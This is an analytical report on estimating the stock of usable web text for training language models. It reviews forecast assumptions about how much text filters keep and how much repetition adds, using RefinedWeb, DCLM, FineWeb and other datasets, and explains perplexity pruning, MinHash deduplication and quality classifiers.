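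To test the value of curated text, the Falcon team trained models of 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, replacing between 1% and 100% of the RefinedWeb text with books, technical writing or conversations. They had cleaned the curated text in a similar way to the web text, which avoids the main flaw of the comparison with The Pile. No proportion significantly raised the average score on common-sense and question-answering tasks, and scores fell noticeably once books or technical writing exceeded half of the data. Conversations lowered scores the least, perhaps because they contain questions and instructions, as the benchmarks do.

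Other mixtures contained more curated text. Liu and colleagues found a blend that scored 47.3, half a point above Pile-CC alone. Google tuned the dataset for its GLaM model partly by benchmark performance, and the resulting mixture was 42% filtered web pages, 27% conversations, 20% books and 6% Wikipedia. When Xie and colleagues applied their method to the same dataset without using benchmark results, it produced a mixture with 51% web pages and 17% books.

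Even the developers with the strongest case for web text used other sources too. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* lists the composition of the Falcon training data alongside that of earlier mixtures. "Selected web" here means pages from a chosen set of sites, such as news, or pages that users had upvoted.

| Training data | General web | Selected web | Books | Technical | Code | Conversations | Tokens used in training |
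|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60% | 22% | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 300 billion |
| The Pile | 18% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 7% | 10% | 340 billion |
| Chinchilla | 55% | 10% | 30% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 1.4 trillion |
| LLaMA | 82% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1.4 trillion |
| Falcon | 84% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 3.5 trillion |

Books, technical writing, code and conversations made up 18% of GPT-3's training text and 16% of Falcon's. But Falcon was trained on so much more text that its 16% comes to 560 billion tokens, ten times the amount in GPT-3 and more than a full training run on The Pile. Developers can therefore use more curated text even while its share stays low. The low share may also reflect scarcity, since a developer who needs trillions of tokens will run out of suitable books long before web pages.

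Falcon's recipe dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence of how developers weight curated text in 2026. The shares are also averages over a whole training run, so they don't show whether a developer spread the best papers and books evenly or saved them for the final stage.

### Judging documents instead of sources

The distinction between web text and curated text was never very clear. Although Penedo and colleagues had blocked the best-known curated sources, the most common sites in RefinedWeb include the New York Times, CNN and the scientific publishers Springer and BioMed Central. Editors and peer reviewers had checked much of this text before it was crawled. Under the 2022 approach, the same article could count as a paper if a developer obtained it from a research archive and as a web page if it came from Common Crawl.

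The experiments show that the distinction between curated and web text is a bad basis for measuring the stock of usable training data. After similar cleaning, the scores for The Pile and RefinedWeb differed by 1.0 point, which is close to the noise. Cleaning RefinedWeb's pages raised their score by 3.5 points, from 52.7% to 56.2%. Choosing which web documents to keep, including which duplicates to remove, mattered more than choosing between the web and a curated collection.

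Forecasters who accept this evidence can no longer estimate the supply of good text by counting only books and papers. Villalobos and colleagues therefore made their estimate of the stock of high-quality text about five times larger. They still could not count every web page, because the same experiments had shown that models perform worse when low-quality pages are left in the training data.

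## How the 2024 forecast adjusts a single web stock for quality

Villalobos and colleagues estimated an effective stock of about 300T tokens from the indexed web's 510T by putting the share of text retained between 10% and 40% and capping the repetition multiplier at 5. The retention range is a judgement based on two studies, and its lower end seems to come from a misreading of one of them.

### From a definition to a number

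Under the forecasters' working definition, one dataset is of higher quality than another of similar size if models perform better after training on it. This definition ranks datasets but doesn't give a number of tokens to subtract from 510T, so Villalobos and colleagues asked how much low-quality text developers remove to get the best performance in practice.

The forecast needs a retention share, which is the share of a crawl left when filtering produces the best model. A developer could find it by sorting the crawl by quality and deleting text from the bottom, training a new model after each cut. The models would improve while the cuts removed spam, then get worse once the cuts began to remove useful text.

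Each cut also makes the dataset smaller, but the definition applies to datasets of similar size. An experimenter can keep the comparison fair by giving every model the same amount of training, but a model with less text then trains on it more times. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the text's quality and the harm from repeating it.

The forecasters believe "with 95% certainty" that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly compromising performance. This estimate addresses a slightly different question from the one they started with, because the share that gives the best model may be much smaller than the largest share that does little harm. For example, if deleting half of the text improves a model by 1%, the best share is half, but keeping everything would sacrifice only 1%. The larger share is arguably more relevant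 to a forecast of when text runs out, because developers short of text would accept a small loss in performance.

### What the RefinedWeb filters removed

One of the two studies behind the range is the RefinedWeb paper, by Penedo and colleagues. Villalobos and colleagues say that its filtering stage reduced the web dataset by around 30%, but the paper reports that the filters removed 50.8% of the text. The same filters removed 16% of C4, 27% of The Pile, and 25% and 40% of the two editions of OSCAR. Other teams had already cleaned some of those datasets, so there was less left to remove. The source of the 30% is unclear, but it may be the average of all five figures, which is 32%.

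RefinedWeb's retention share also depends on where the count begins. Only 48% of the crawled documents passed the first stage, in which Penedo and colleagues blocked unwanted sites, extracted the text and discarded non-English pages. The language filter removed most of the documents lost at this stage.

| Stage | Share of all crawled documents | Share of extracted English text |
|---|---|---|
| Original crawl | 100% | – |
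| English text extracted | 48% | 100% |
| After quality filters | 23% | 49% |
| After deduplication | about 12% | 25% |

The finished dataset is thus about 12% of the crawl, or 25% of the English text in it. The forecast should use the share of deduplicated text that a quality filter would keep. The 12% is unsuitable because it excludes non-English pages regardless of quality, while the forecast's 510T tokens include all languages. If duplicates are equally common among good and bad pages, the filter keeps 49% of deduplicated text, which is above the 10–40% range. If it removed 30%, the forecasters' figure, it would keep 70%.

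These shares also don't show where performance peaks. Each stage of cleaning improved the models, but Penedo and colleagues did not try a series of stricter filters on the same crawl. When they applied their own cleaning to C4, which its builders had already filtered strictly, the resulting model scored 56.4%, against 56.2% for RefinedWeb, a difference well within the noise. But they remark that such strict cleaning would reject too much text for the dataset they wanted, of 3 to 6 trillion tokens, although it might suit shorter training runs. The share they kept therefore partly reflects how much text they needed.

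### How Marion and colleagues pruned filtered text

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the experiment with successive cuts. The team, at the AI company Cohere's research lab, began with a random sample of 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl's May 2022 snapshot. Rule-based filters had already removed repetitive documents, documents full of special characters, and explicit or toxic text. The team tested whether removing more of the sample would help.

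The researchers joined the documents end to end, cut them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and scored each sequence by its perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The model that scores the text is called the reference model, and the largest one had 52 billion parameters. A sequence can contain the end of one document and the beginning of another, so the shares in this study are of text passages, not web pages.

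For each scoring method, the team kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the sequences, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new model of 124 million parameters on them. Every model trained on 33 billion tokens, which is 4.4 passes over the full sample, about 9 over half of it, or about 44 over a tenth. The team then measured each model's perplexity on 266 million unseen tokens from the same filtered snapshot.

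Keeping the middle half of the ranking, as scored by the largest reference model, gave the best result, lowering test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on the full sample. Keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping only the most predictable text gave the worst results, perhaps because much of it is boilerplate from which a model learns little. Two other, more elaborate scoring methods never beat training on the full sample.

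The best share to keep also depended on the reference model. With the 13- and 52-billion-parameter reference models, keeping the middle 30% or 50% was better than keeping 70%. With 124-million-parameter reference models, keeping 70% was best. A weaker reference model makes more scoring mistakes, so each further cut removes more good text. The finding that keeping half is best therefore applies to a particular reference model, and a better one might have justified deleting even more.

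An improvement of about 1% is small, and some of it may be noise. When Marion and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters, pruning by perplexity improved the result by up to 1.5%. But some models trained on a random part of the sample also did better than the model trained on all of it, even though deleting text at random cannot improve its average quality. The team also tested the smaller models on six language-understanding tasks after some additional training. The model trained on the middle half scored higher than the one trained on the full sample on four tasks and lower on two, and no score changed by more than 1.3 points.

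The study gives good evidence that a developer could discard half of this sample without harm. It doesn't show that the discarded half was unusable, since including it made the model only about 1% worse. Villalobos and colleagues consider such techniques modestly helpful and note that pruning in this study brought a smaller gain than tripling the dataset would have.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, got a different result when they filtered by perplexity. They scored their text with a model trained on Wikipedia and found that keeping the most predictable quarter helped. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks rather than perplexity on web text, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but the researchers disagreed about which part of the ranking to keep despite using the same kind of score.

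### What the 10% and the 40% are shares of

In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues interpret the pruning experiment as follows: ordinary filters first reduced the crawl to 20% of its original size, and pruning then removed half of the remainder, leaving 10% of the original. The bottom of their range presumably comes from this figure.

But Marion and colleagues write that their 7.6 billion tokens are about 20% of the full snapshot because they downsampled it at random to save computing power. Random sampling doesn't improve the quality of the text, so this step shouldn't count as a quality filter. Without it, the study supports keeping half of the filtered text, and the 20% doesn't show how much the earlier filters removed.

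The 20% can't refer to the raw crawl in any case. If 7.6 billion tokens are a fifth of the snapshot, the whole snapshot held 38 billion. A monthly crawl of about 2.1 billion pages, like the one from August 2026, contains roughly

2.1 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.7 trillion tokens,

which is about a hundred times as many. The May 2022 crawl may have been somewhat larger or smaller, but not by a factor of a hundred. Marion and colleagues were probably describing a version of the snapshot that someone had already reduced a great deal. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of the raw crawl their best half represents.

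The forecast does not explain its upper end of 40%, but combining the two studies can give a figure close to it. If RefinedWeb's filters keep 70% of the text, as the forecasters believed, and pruning then keeps half of that, 35% remains. Using the 49% that Penedo and colleagues measured instead gives about 25%. Both calculations assume that the rule-based filters in the two studies have roughly the same effect. Since 25% is well inside the range, the range may be reasonable even though its lower end has little support.

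The forecasters also apply a range that describes deduplicated text to 510T tokens that still contain duplicates. Their estimate counts each web page once, but it counts every copy of an article that appears on several sites. In RefinedWeb, deduplication removed about half of the text that the filters had kept. Some of those duplicates came from repeat visits to the same page, which the 510T already excludes, so the missing correction would remove somewhere between none and half of the effective stock, reducing it from 300T to 150T at most.

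### How much repeated use adds

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on parts of C4 and fitted a curve for the value of repeated passes. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from this study that repetition can multiply a dataset by at most 3 to 15. The 3 and 15 probably come from two versions of the fit, in which the constant for repeated data is 2.9 and 15.4. This constant is the most that all repeated passes together can add, in multiples of the original text. The first pass also counts, so the maximum multipliers are actually 3.9 and 16.4.

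The forecasters then reduced the upper figure from 15 to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically made. Each pass teaches a model less than the one before, so on the curve with the larger constant, a multiplier of 5 takes between five and six passes, while 15 takes about 38. The cap of 5 therefore assumes slightly more repetition than was usual in 2024. It is a judgement about how many passes developers will find worthwhile, and they might find more worthwhile once fresh text becomes scarce.

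Villalobos and colleagues treat the retention share and the multiplier for repeated passes as independent, but the pruning experiment suggests they are connected. The middle half of the sample did best when the model went over it about nine times. If a developer stops after five or six passes, the same amount of training requires more text, so the best share to keep could be larger.

### Multiplying the factors

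The paper implies a repetition multiplier of 3 to 5, while Villalobos and colleagues give 2 to 5 in their summary on Epoch AI's website. The table applies the possible combinations to the 510T tokens of the indexed web. Its middle row uses 20%, twice the lower limit and half the upper one.

| Share of text kept | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102T | 153T | 255T |
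| 20% | 204T | 306T | 510T |
| 40% | 408T | 612T | 1,020T |

The low case is 102T and the high case 1,020T, almost exactly the ends of the published 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T. For a middle case, the geometric midpoint of 2 and 5 is about 3.2, and

510T × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 320T,

which is close to the reported 300T.

The agreement at the ends is partly a coincidence, because these cases treat the 510T as exact even though its 95% interval is wide. If the ranges for quality and repetition are also 95% intervals, and all three inputs follow log-normal distributions, the 90% interval for the product is about 80T to 1,250T. In a log-normal distribution, half and double the middle value are equally far from the middle. The published interval is somewhat narrower, perhaps because of rounding.

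In the same calculation, the raw stock accounts for about three quarters of the estimate's variance, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the retention share for less than a fifth. Based on the forecasters' numbers, counting web pages more accurately would reduce the uncertainty more than settling what counts as good text. But this assumes that the 10–40% range for the retention share is wide enough. If the true range were 5% to 70%, the retention share would contribute almost as much uncertainty as the raw stock.

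The paper's figures show an effective stock of about 400T instead of 300T. The different multipliers could explain this, since a range of 3 to 5 has a geometric midpoint of 3.9, which gives a middle case of just under 400T. Growth could also explain it, because the 400T refers to the point in 2028 when datasets reach the stock, and four years of growth at 5% would raise 320T to about 390T. The difference is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of ten.

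### Why the estimate grew about thirtyfold

In 2022, the researchers had estimated the high-quality stock at about 10T tokens, so the new figure of 300T is about thirty times as large. Their website summary attributes a factor of 5 to carefully filtered web text and a factor of 2 to 5 to repetition. Starting from 10T, these factors give

10T × 5 × 2 = 100T

at the low end and 250T at the high end. Even the high end falls a little short of 300T.

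The factor of 5 appears too small. It raises the stock from 10T to 50T, which is a tenth of the indexed web, the bottom of the forecasters' range. If 20% of the indexed web is usable, the middle of that range, the stock is 102T, ten times the 2022 estimate. Repetition then only has to triple the stock to reach 300T. Admitting filtered web text was therefore probably the bigger of the two changes, by a wider margin than in the summary.

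Nearly all of the increase came from the forecasters' revised view of which text is usable and how often a model can usefully train on it. Newly written text added very little, because the stock grows by at most 10% a year. Further research could change the forecasters' view again, in either direction.

### Applying one share to the whole web

The forecast applies a 10–40% share, derived from Common Crawl, to the whole indexed web, which is about four times as large. Villalobos and colleagues consider Common Crawl a representative sample because its crawler works much like a search engine's and representativeness is one of its stated aims. They also note that Google leaves some of the pages it crawls out of its index for quality reasons. If Google has already excluded many of the worst pages, a filter would keep a larger share of the index than of a raw crawl, and 10–40% would be too low.

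The share is even less certain because the RefinedWeb figures describe English text, and only about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. The forecasters had no comparable measurement for more than half of the stock. Penedo and colleagues warn that developers must adapt such filters to each language, because rules written for English can reject too much text in other languages.

The difference in scale is much greater. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 7.6 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The forecast applies the result to a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 million times as large. Marion and colleagues could discard half of their sample because a small model needed little text, and they had left four fifths of the snapshot unused. A developer who needs hundreds of trillions of tokens has no comparable reserve of unused text.

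## How much text survives each filtering step

The forecast's assumption that developers can use 10–40% of web text looks generous compared with some datasets researchers have built since. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 240T tokens from every Common Crawl archive before 2023 so that teams could test their filters on the same raw text. The paper's own best selection, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8T tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. At that rate, the indexed web's 510T tokens would yield about 8T, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.

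But much of the text that Li and colleagues left out may have been good. A pipeline, the series of programs that turns a crawl into a training set, discards text because it is in the wrong language, because it duplicates other text, or because a filter judges it poor. Only the third kind of loss is evidence about quality, but published totals usually combine all three. The losses can be roughly separated using results from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). As part of a study of whether large models need filters at all, Mohri and colleagues ran several filters separately on a random sample of 670 million tokens from the same pool.

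### Extracting the text

Text extraction is the first step. Common Crawl's ready-made text files still contain many of the menus and advertisements that a good extractor would remove. Li and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on these files and on the output of two extractors, Resiliparse and Trafilatura. They measured accuracy across 22 tasks on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The models trained on the extractors' output scored 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the model trained on the ready-made files. All three datasets had gone through the same filters, which supports the RefinedWeb team's suspicion that later cleaning cannot fully repair a bad extraction.

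Extraction discards text before anyone counts tokens, so retention shares rarely include this loss, but it affects every later share and can make those shares higher. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) ran the same filters on the output of three extractors. The filters kept 19% of the tokens from Resiliparse, 43% from Trafilatura and 50% from jusText, although models trained on the three results scored within a point of one another. jusText ignores paragraphs with too few common words such as "the" and "of", so it had probably already removed much of what the filters would have rejected.

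A bad extraction can also make a filter reject good text. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of European Portuguese from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Before filtering, they deleted very short lines and repeated lines within each document. On a test collection of news sites and government pages, this raised the number of documents that passed all the filtering rules from 9.2 million to 10.9 million. One of the added documents was a news report that the filters would have rejected because its raw version ended in a list of page numbers.

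### Blocking sites and other languages

Most pipelines check each page's address against a list of banned words or sites, mainly to keep out pornography and malware. This step usually removes little. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, puts the loss at about 1% of documents, and Gowtham and colleagues lost about 7% of their tokens.

Language identification removes far more text. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language, and the pipeline rejects the page if the estimate is too low. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a cutoff of 65% for English in *The FineWeb Datasets*. An English filter rejects excellent Portuguese reporting along with Portuguese spam. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues studied, an English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, so a pipeline that accepted every English page, however bad, would still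 discard over 70% of the pool. A final share of 1% or 2% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the web is bad.

The 28.2% probably understates the amount of English, since about 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English. Tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to split other languages into more pieces, which inflates their share of the tokens. The filter may also reject some English pages because the classifier gives them a low confidence score.

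How much the language filter appears to remove depends on when it runs. In the Olmo 3 pipeline it removed only 2.5% of the documents, because other rules had already removed 76% by the time it ran. Other steps presumably removed some too, since the pipeline kept 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents (about 15%). The developers put the English filter last because it was the slowest. The order doesn't affect which documents survive, only which filter is counted as removing a page that would fail several. Gowtham and colleagues' language filter removed 4%, probably because jusText had already dropped most text in other languages.

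### Checking the form of a page

Rule-based filters use features that a program can count without understanding the text, such as line length or the number of repeated phrases. Vinagre and colleagues published an example of the text each rule rejected.

| Reason for rejection | Rejected document |
|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | Notices of concerts by two bands, with nearly the same sentence for each city |
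| Too few common words | A newspaper death notice made up mostly of names |
| Too few letters compared with other characters | A news item about a cinema festival, with several dates and prices |
| Too short | A headline about the footballer Ronaldo, followed by a redirection message |
| Too long | A document of 237,000 tokens that begins as political commentary |
| Too few lines with closing punctuation | An invitation to download an app, followed by the word "advertisement" |
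| Too many short lines | A radio station's list of songs |

Not all of the rejected documents are badly written. The repetition filter, for example, also rejected short celebrity stories that displayed a photo caption and then quoted it. Vinagre and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the worst documents that each filter had removed and measured how well four language models predicted them. Documents with poor punctuation, odd lengths and similar faults were harder to predict than the accepted text. Repetitive documents were the easiest of all, as one would expect, since a phrase is easier to predict once it has appeared several times.

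In the sample studied by Mohri and colleagues, a repetition filter alone kept 45.3% of the tokens. A stop-word filter, which required at least two occurrences of very common English words, kept 50.4%. If the English, repetition and stop-word filters rejected text independently of one another, all three together would keep

0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504 ≈ 6.4%.

The RefinedWeb recipe, as Mohri and colleagues reproduced it, contains all three filters and several others, yet it kept 13%, twice as much as the multiplication predicts. This is because the filters overlap. A page in Thai, for example, is likely to fail both the English filter and the stop-word filter. Because of this overlap, adding up the losses from separate filters overstates the total loss. The losses that Gowtham and colleagues list for 24 filters add up to about 109% of the text.

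The English filter is part of the RefinedWeb recipe, so everything the recipe kept had passed as English. The recipe therefore kept

13 ÷ 28.2 ≈ 46%

of the English text. The RefinedWeb team had measured 49% on a different sample, before deduplication, which is remarkably close. Together the two measurements suggest that ordinary rules reject about half of the English text in a crawl.

Small changes to a rule can still have a large effect. C4's builders deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues tried this on one crawl and found that it removed about 30% of the tokens. When they instead rejected documents in which at most 12% of the lines ended in punctuation, they removed 10%. This rule and two other new ones together removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%, more than the C4 rule did.

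### Removing copies

Most pipelines look for near-copies of a document as well as exact ones, usually with a method called MinHash. Penedo and colleagues split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either.

Comparing all pairs of documents directly would take far too long. MinHash instead converts every sequence into a number with a hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, and stores only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8, and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

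1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The method catches 5% of document pairs that are 50% similar, 77% of those that are 75% similar, and nearly all of those that are 90% similar. The pipeline then keeps one document from each group of duplicates.

Finding short passages repeated on otherwise different pages requires another method, which searches for identical strings of characters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from Common Crawl, where a drop-down menu listing the months of the year occurred 156,000 times.

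Deduplication removes a larger share from a larger sample because a small sample seldom contains two copies of the same page. Suppose that a page has k copies in the full pool and that the sample includes each copy with probability p. The sample then contains kp copies on average, and deduplication leaves one if there are any at all. The share that it keeps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) ÷ kp.

If a page has ten copies in the full pool, deduplication keeps 10% of them there, 65% of those in a sample of one in ten, and 99.6% of those in a sample of one in a thousand. The sample that Mohri and colleagues used contains about one token in 360,000. Even the menu with 156,000 copies would appear in it less than once on average, if the copies were spread evenly through a pool of that size. They note that their sample probably had a much smaller fraction of duplicates than Common Crawl as a whole. This may explain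 why the DCLM-Baseline recipe kept 2.1% of the sample but only 1.6% of the full pool.

Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens of English text. Removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, while removing them across all snapshots reduced it to 4 trillion. Both methods started with the same text, so neither figure measures its quality.

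The wider deduplication made the dataset worse in one respect. Penedo and colleagues worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so a page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot contained a similar one. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The researchers trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating that text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because well-kept pages tend to stay online and appear in later crawls.

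Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which was reasonable for training a model. But the same page can appear in FineWeb once for each snapshot, so the dataset's size is a poor guide to the stock of distinct text. The forecast already allows for repeated use with a separate multiplier, so including these copies in the stock would count the benefit of repetition twice. The 4T figure is the better starting point for estimating distinct English text, and it is close to the 5T that the RefinedWeb team found.

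### Selecting documents with a classifier

Many pipelines end with a classifier that gives each remaining document a quality score. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents that most resembled a set of instructions and explanatory answers. Models trained on the top 15% or 20% scored lower on the paper's main set of tasks.

In the smaller sample, deduplication and the classifier together reduced the text from 13% of the tokens to 2.1%. About a sixth of the tokens survived, which is more than a tenth, probably because the selected documents were longer than average. Of every 100 tokens in the sample, the English filter rejected about 72, the other rules rejected 15, and deduplication and the classifier rejected 11, which left 2. The 72 include foreign-language text that would also have failed the other rules, but nobody measured how much.

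Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, by using a classifier to rate every document from 0 to 5 and keeping those that scored at least 3. This reduced 15T tokens to 1.3T, or 9%. The selection contains relatively little about business, entertainment and travel, so an accurate, well-written guide to a seaside town would be more likely to fail than an equally good history lesson. Text that fails this kind of test can still be useful. A model trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts than one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

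A classifier could also recover good documents that the rules reject by mistake. Vinagre and colleagues tested this by scoring the documents first and exempting the best ones from the rules, but they kept only 0.4% more documents. At least in their collection, the rules rejected few documents that the classifier rated highly.

### Measured shares and what they are shares of

Some published figures combine the effects of several steps, which cannot be separated. *Dolma* (2024), a report on a 3T-token training dataset, gives a single figure for language filtering and a first round of deduplication, which together reduced the crawl from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. The table gives the main shares from all these pipelines. Shares are directly comparable only if they have the same denominator.

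| Filter or dataset | Share kept | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| English filter | 28.2% | Tokens in a 670-million-token sample of the DCLM pool |
| Repetition filter | 45.3% | The same sample |
| Stop-word filter | 50.4% | The same sample |
| RefinedWeb recipe, without deduplication | 13% | The same sample |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe | 2.1% | The same sample |
| DCLM-Baseline, as released | 1.6% (3.8T) | 240T tokens in the full DCLM pool |
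| Dolma, language filter and first deduplication | 15.8% | 175.1 terabytes of Common Crawl |
| FineWeb, deduplicated within snapshots | 56% (20T) | 36T tokens of English text after basic filters |
| FineWeb, deduplicated across snapshots | 11% (4T) | The same 36T tokens |
| FineWeb, as released in 2024 | 42% (15T) | The same 36T tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9% (1.3T) | 15T tokens of FineWeb |
| Olmo 3, rules and English filter | 15% (38.7 billion) | 252.6 billion crawled documents |
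| European Portuguese dataset | 0.5% (24.6 million) | 5.4 billion entries in the web archive |

Per-snapshot deduplication left FineWeb with 20T tokens. Rules borrowed from C4 removed about 7% of those, and the three new rules removed about 22% of the rest, leaving 14.5T in the released version.

Open datasets have grown since then. Vinagre and colleagues give FineWeb's size as 18.5T tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset with two to three times as much non-English text as FineWeb or an earlier HPLT release. Developers who want more text can also keep more languages. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) accepts both Chinese and English web pages. The finished training set contains 20.7T tokens, but that includes code, PDF documents and synthetic text.

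### Losses in other languages

The Portuguese dataset has the lowest share in the table. Vinagre and colleagues started with 5.4 billion archive entries from 1997 to 2024. They wanted European Portuguese, but Brazilian pages greatly outnumber European ones, so they blocked Brazil's entire .br domain along with other unwanted addresses, which left 3.4 billion entries. Text extraction left 1.65 billion documents, the language filter and other rules left 731 million, and deduplication within each collection left 148 million. The classifier and a second deduplication, across collections, reduced these to 24.6 million documents with 41 billion tokens.

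The final 0.5% is a third of the share that Li and colleagues kept, but this does not necessarily mean the Portuguese web is three times worse. Deduplication within each collection removed 80% of the documents that had passed the rules. Arquivo.pt crawls some news sites every day, so it holds many copies of the same pages. The second deduplication and the classifier then removed 77% of the remaining tokens, a drop that Vinagre and colleagues attribute mainly to overlap between collections.

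The language filter and the rules together kept 44% of the extracted documents. The rules alone must have kept somewhat more, close to the 46% and 49% for English. The comparison is rough because Vinagre and colleagues had already cleaned up the documents and blocked many Brazilian sites. Still, it gives some support to the idea that ordinary rules, when properly adapted, reject similar shares of documents in different languages.

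The share of text that survives can be much lower when the filtering pipeline isn't adapted to the language. *SWEb* (2024) compares two pipelines on the same crawled pages in Scandinavian languages, and the one designed for those languages kept 60% more tokens than FineWeb's. A forecaster who measured the stock of Scandinavian text with FineWeb's pipeline would therefore get a considerably smaller estimate.

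### Applying the shares to the forecast

Villalobos and colleagues estimated a raw stock of 510T tokens in all languages and assumed that 10–40% of it was usable, or 51T to 204T before any repetition. The measured shares give very different results depending on whether text in other languages counts as a loss. Applying the RefinedWeb recipe's 13% directly gives 66T, but this treats every non-English page as worthless. If pages in other languages pass the rules as often as English ones, the right share is 46%, and the stock is

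510T × 0.46 ≈ 235T.

The table shows both calculations for several filters. The FineWeb rows assume that FineWeb's basic filters, some of which Penedo and colleagues took from the RefinedWeb recipe, keep the same share of text as that recipe. These rows leave out FineWeb's deduplication because the forecast's share is meant to apply to text without duplicates.

| Filter | Share of all text | Resulting stock | Share of English text | Stock if other languages are similar |
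|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 66T | 46% | 235T |
| All FineWeb rules | 10% | 50T | 35% | 176T |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe | 2.1% | 11T | 7.4% | 38T |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.8% | 4T | 3% | 15T |

After the correction for language, the FineWeb rules keep a share of text near the top of the forecast's 10–40% range, and the RefinedWeb rules keep slightly more than 40%. Both classifier-based selections keep less than 10%. That range is therefore a reasonable assumption for a developer who uses rules alone, but too high for one who needs text of DCLM-Baseline's standard. Going from the RefinedWeb rules to the DCLM-Baseline recipe shrinks the stock by a factor of six, more than the factor of four between the ends of the forecast's range. FineWeb-Edu is stricter still, and the largest and smallest stocks in the last column differ by a factor of about fifteen, almost as much as the factor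 of sixteen in the estimate of the raw stock.

Several corrections could move these figures. The 510T still contains copies of the same text on different sites, so the number of distinct tokens is lower in every row. Using DCLM-Baseline's share of the full pool, 1.6%, gives 29T after the language correction instead of 38T. But 29T is probably too low for the forecast, because the pool has 200 billion documents while Common Crawl has only about 75 billion unique addresses, so many of the documents are repeat visits that the 510T already excludes. The shares also come only from pages that Common Crawl has fetched. As Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never visited, and the unvisited pages may be better or worse than the rest.

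The strictest filters also come from tests in which text was plentiful. Li and colleagues chose their cutoff by training 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, far fewer than the 3.8T in the finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues note that 3.8T is too little for a compute-optimal trillion-parameter model, which would need about 20T under the usual rule. Even training on 15T tokens, as Llama 3 did, would require about four passes over DCLM-Baseline, unless the developer also accepted pages with lower scores.

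## How a quality score is made and what it measures

DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, the two strictest selections of English web text, were both made by scoring each document and rejecting those below a cutoff. The score can reflect how well a language model predicts the text, how much the text resembles a set of chosen examples, or how highly a large language model would rate it. A document can score well on one measure and badly on another.

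### How predictable the text is

A perplexity filter gives its lowest scores to the documents that a reference model predicts best. Li and colleagues trained a reference model with 154 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, then kept the web text with the lowest perplexity. The score partly measures similarity to the reference model's training data, because a model is better at predicting the kinds of text it was trained on.

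Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *ScalingFilter* that selecting for low perplexity also favours simple and repetitive text. When they tested a perplexity filter, they kept only the documents between the 15th and 85th percentiles. They also proposed another score, the perplexity under a small model divided by the perplexity under a larger one. A high ratio means that the larger model predicts the text much better, presumably because the text has some structure that the small one misses.

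The researchers compared these filters by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on the 70% of documents that each filter kept. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.2% with a random 70%, 50.2% with the perplexity filter and 51.3% with the ratio. A classifier of the kind described next scored 50.7%. The choice of filter mattered less than using one at all, at least with such a lenient cutoff.

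### How much the text resembles chosen examples

The DCLM classifier uses fastText, a program that sorts texts by the words and short word sequences they contain. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random pages from their reproduction of RefinedWeb. For a new document, the classifier outputs the probability that it belongs with the good examples.

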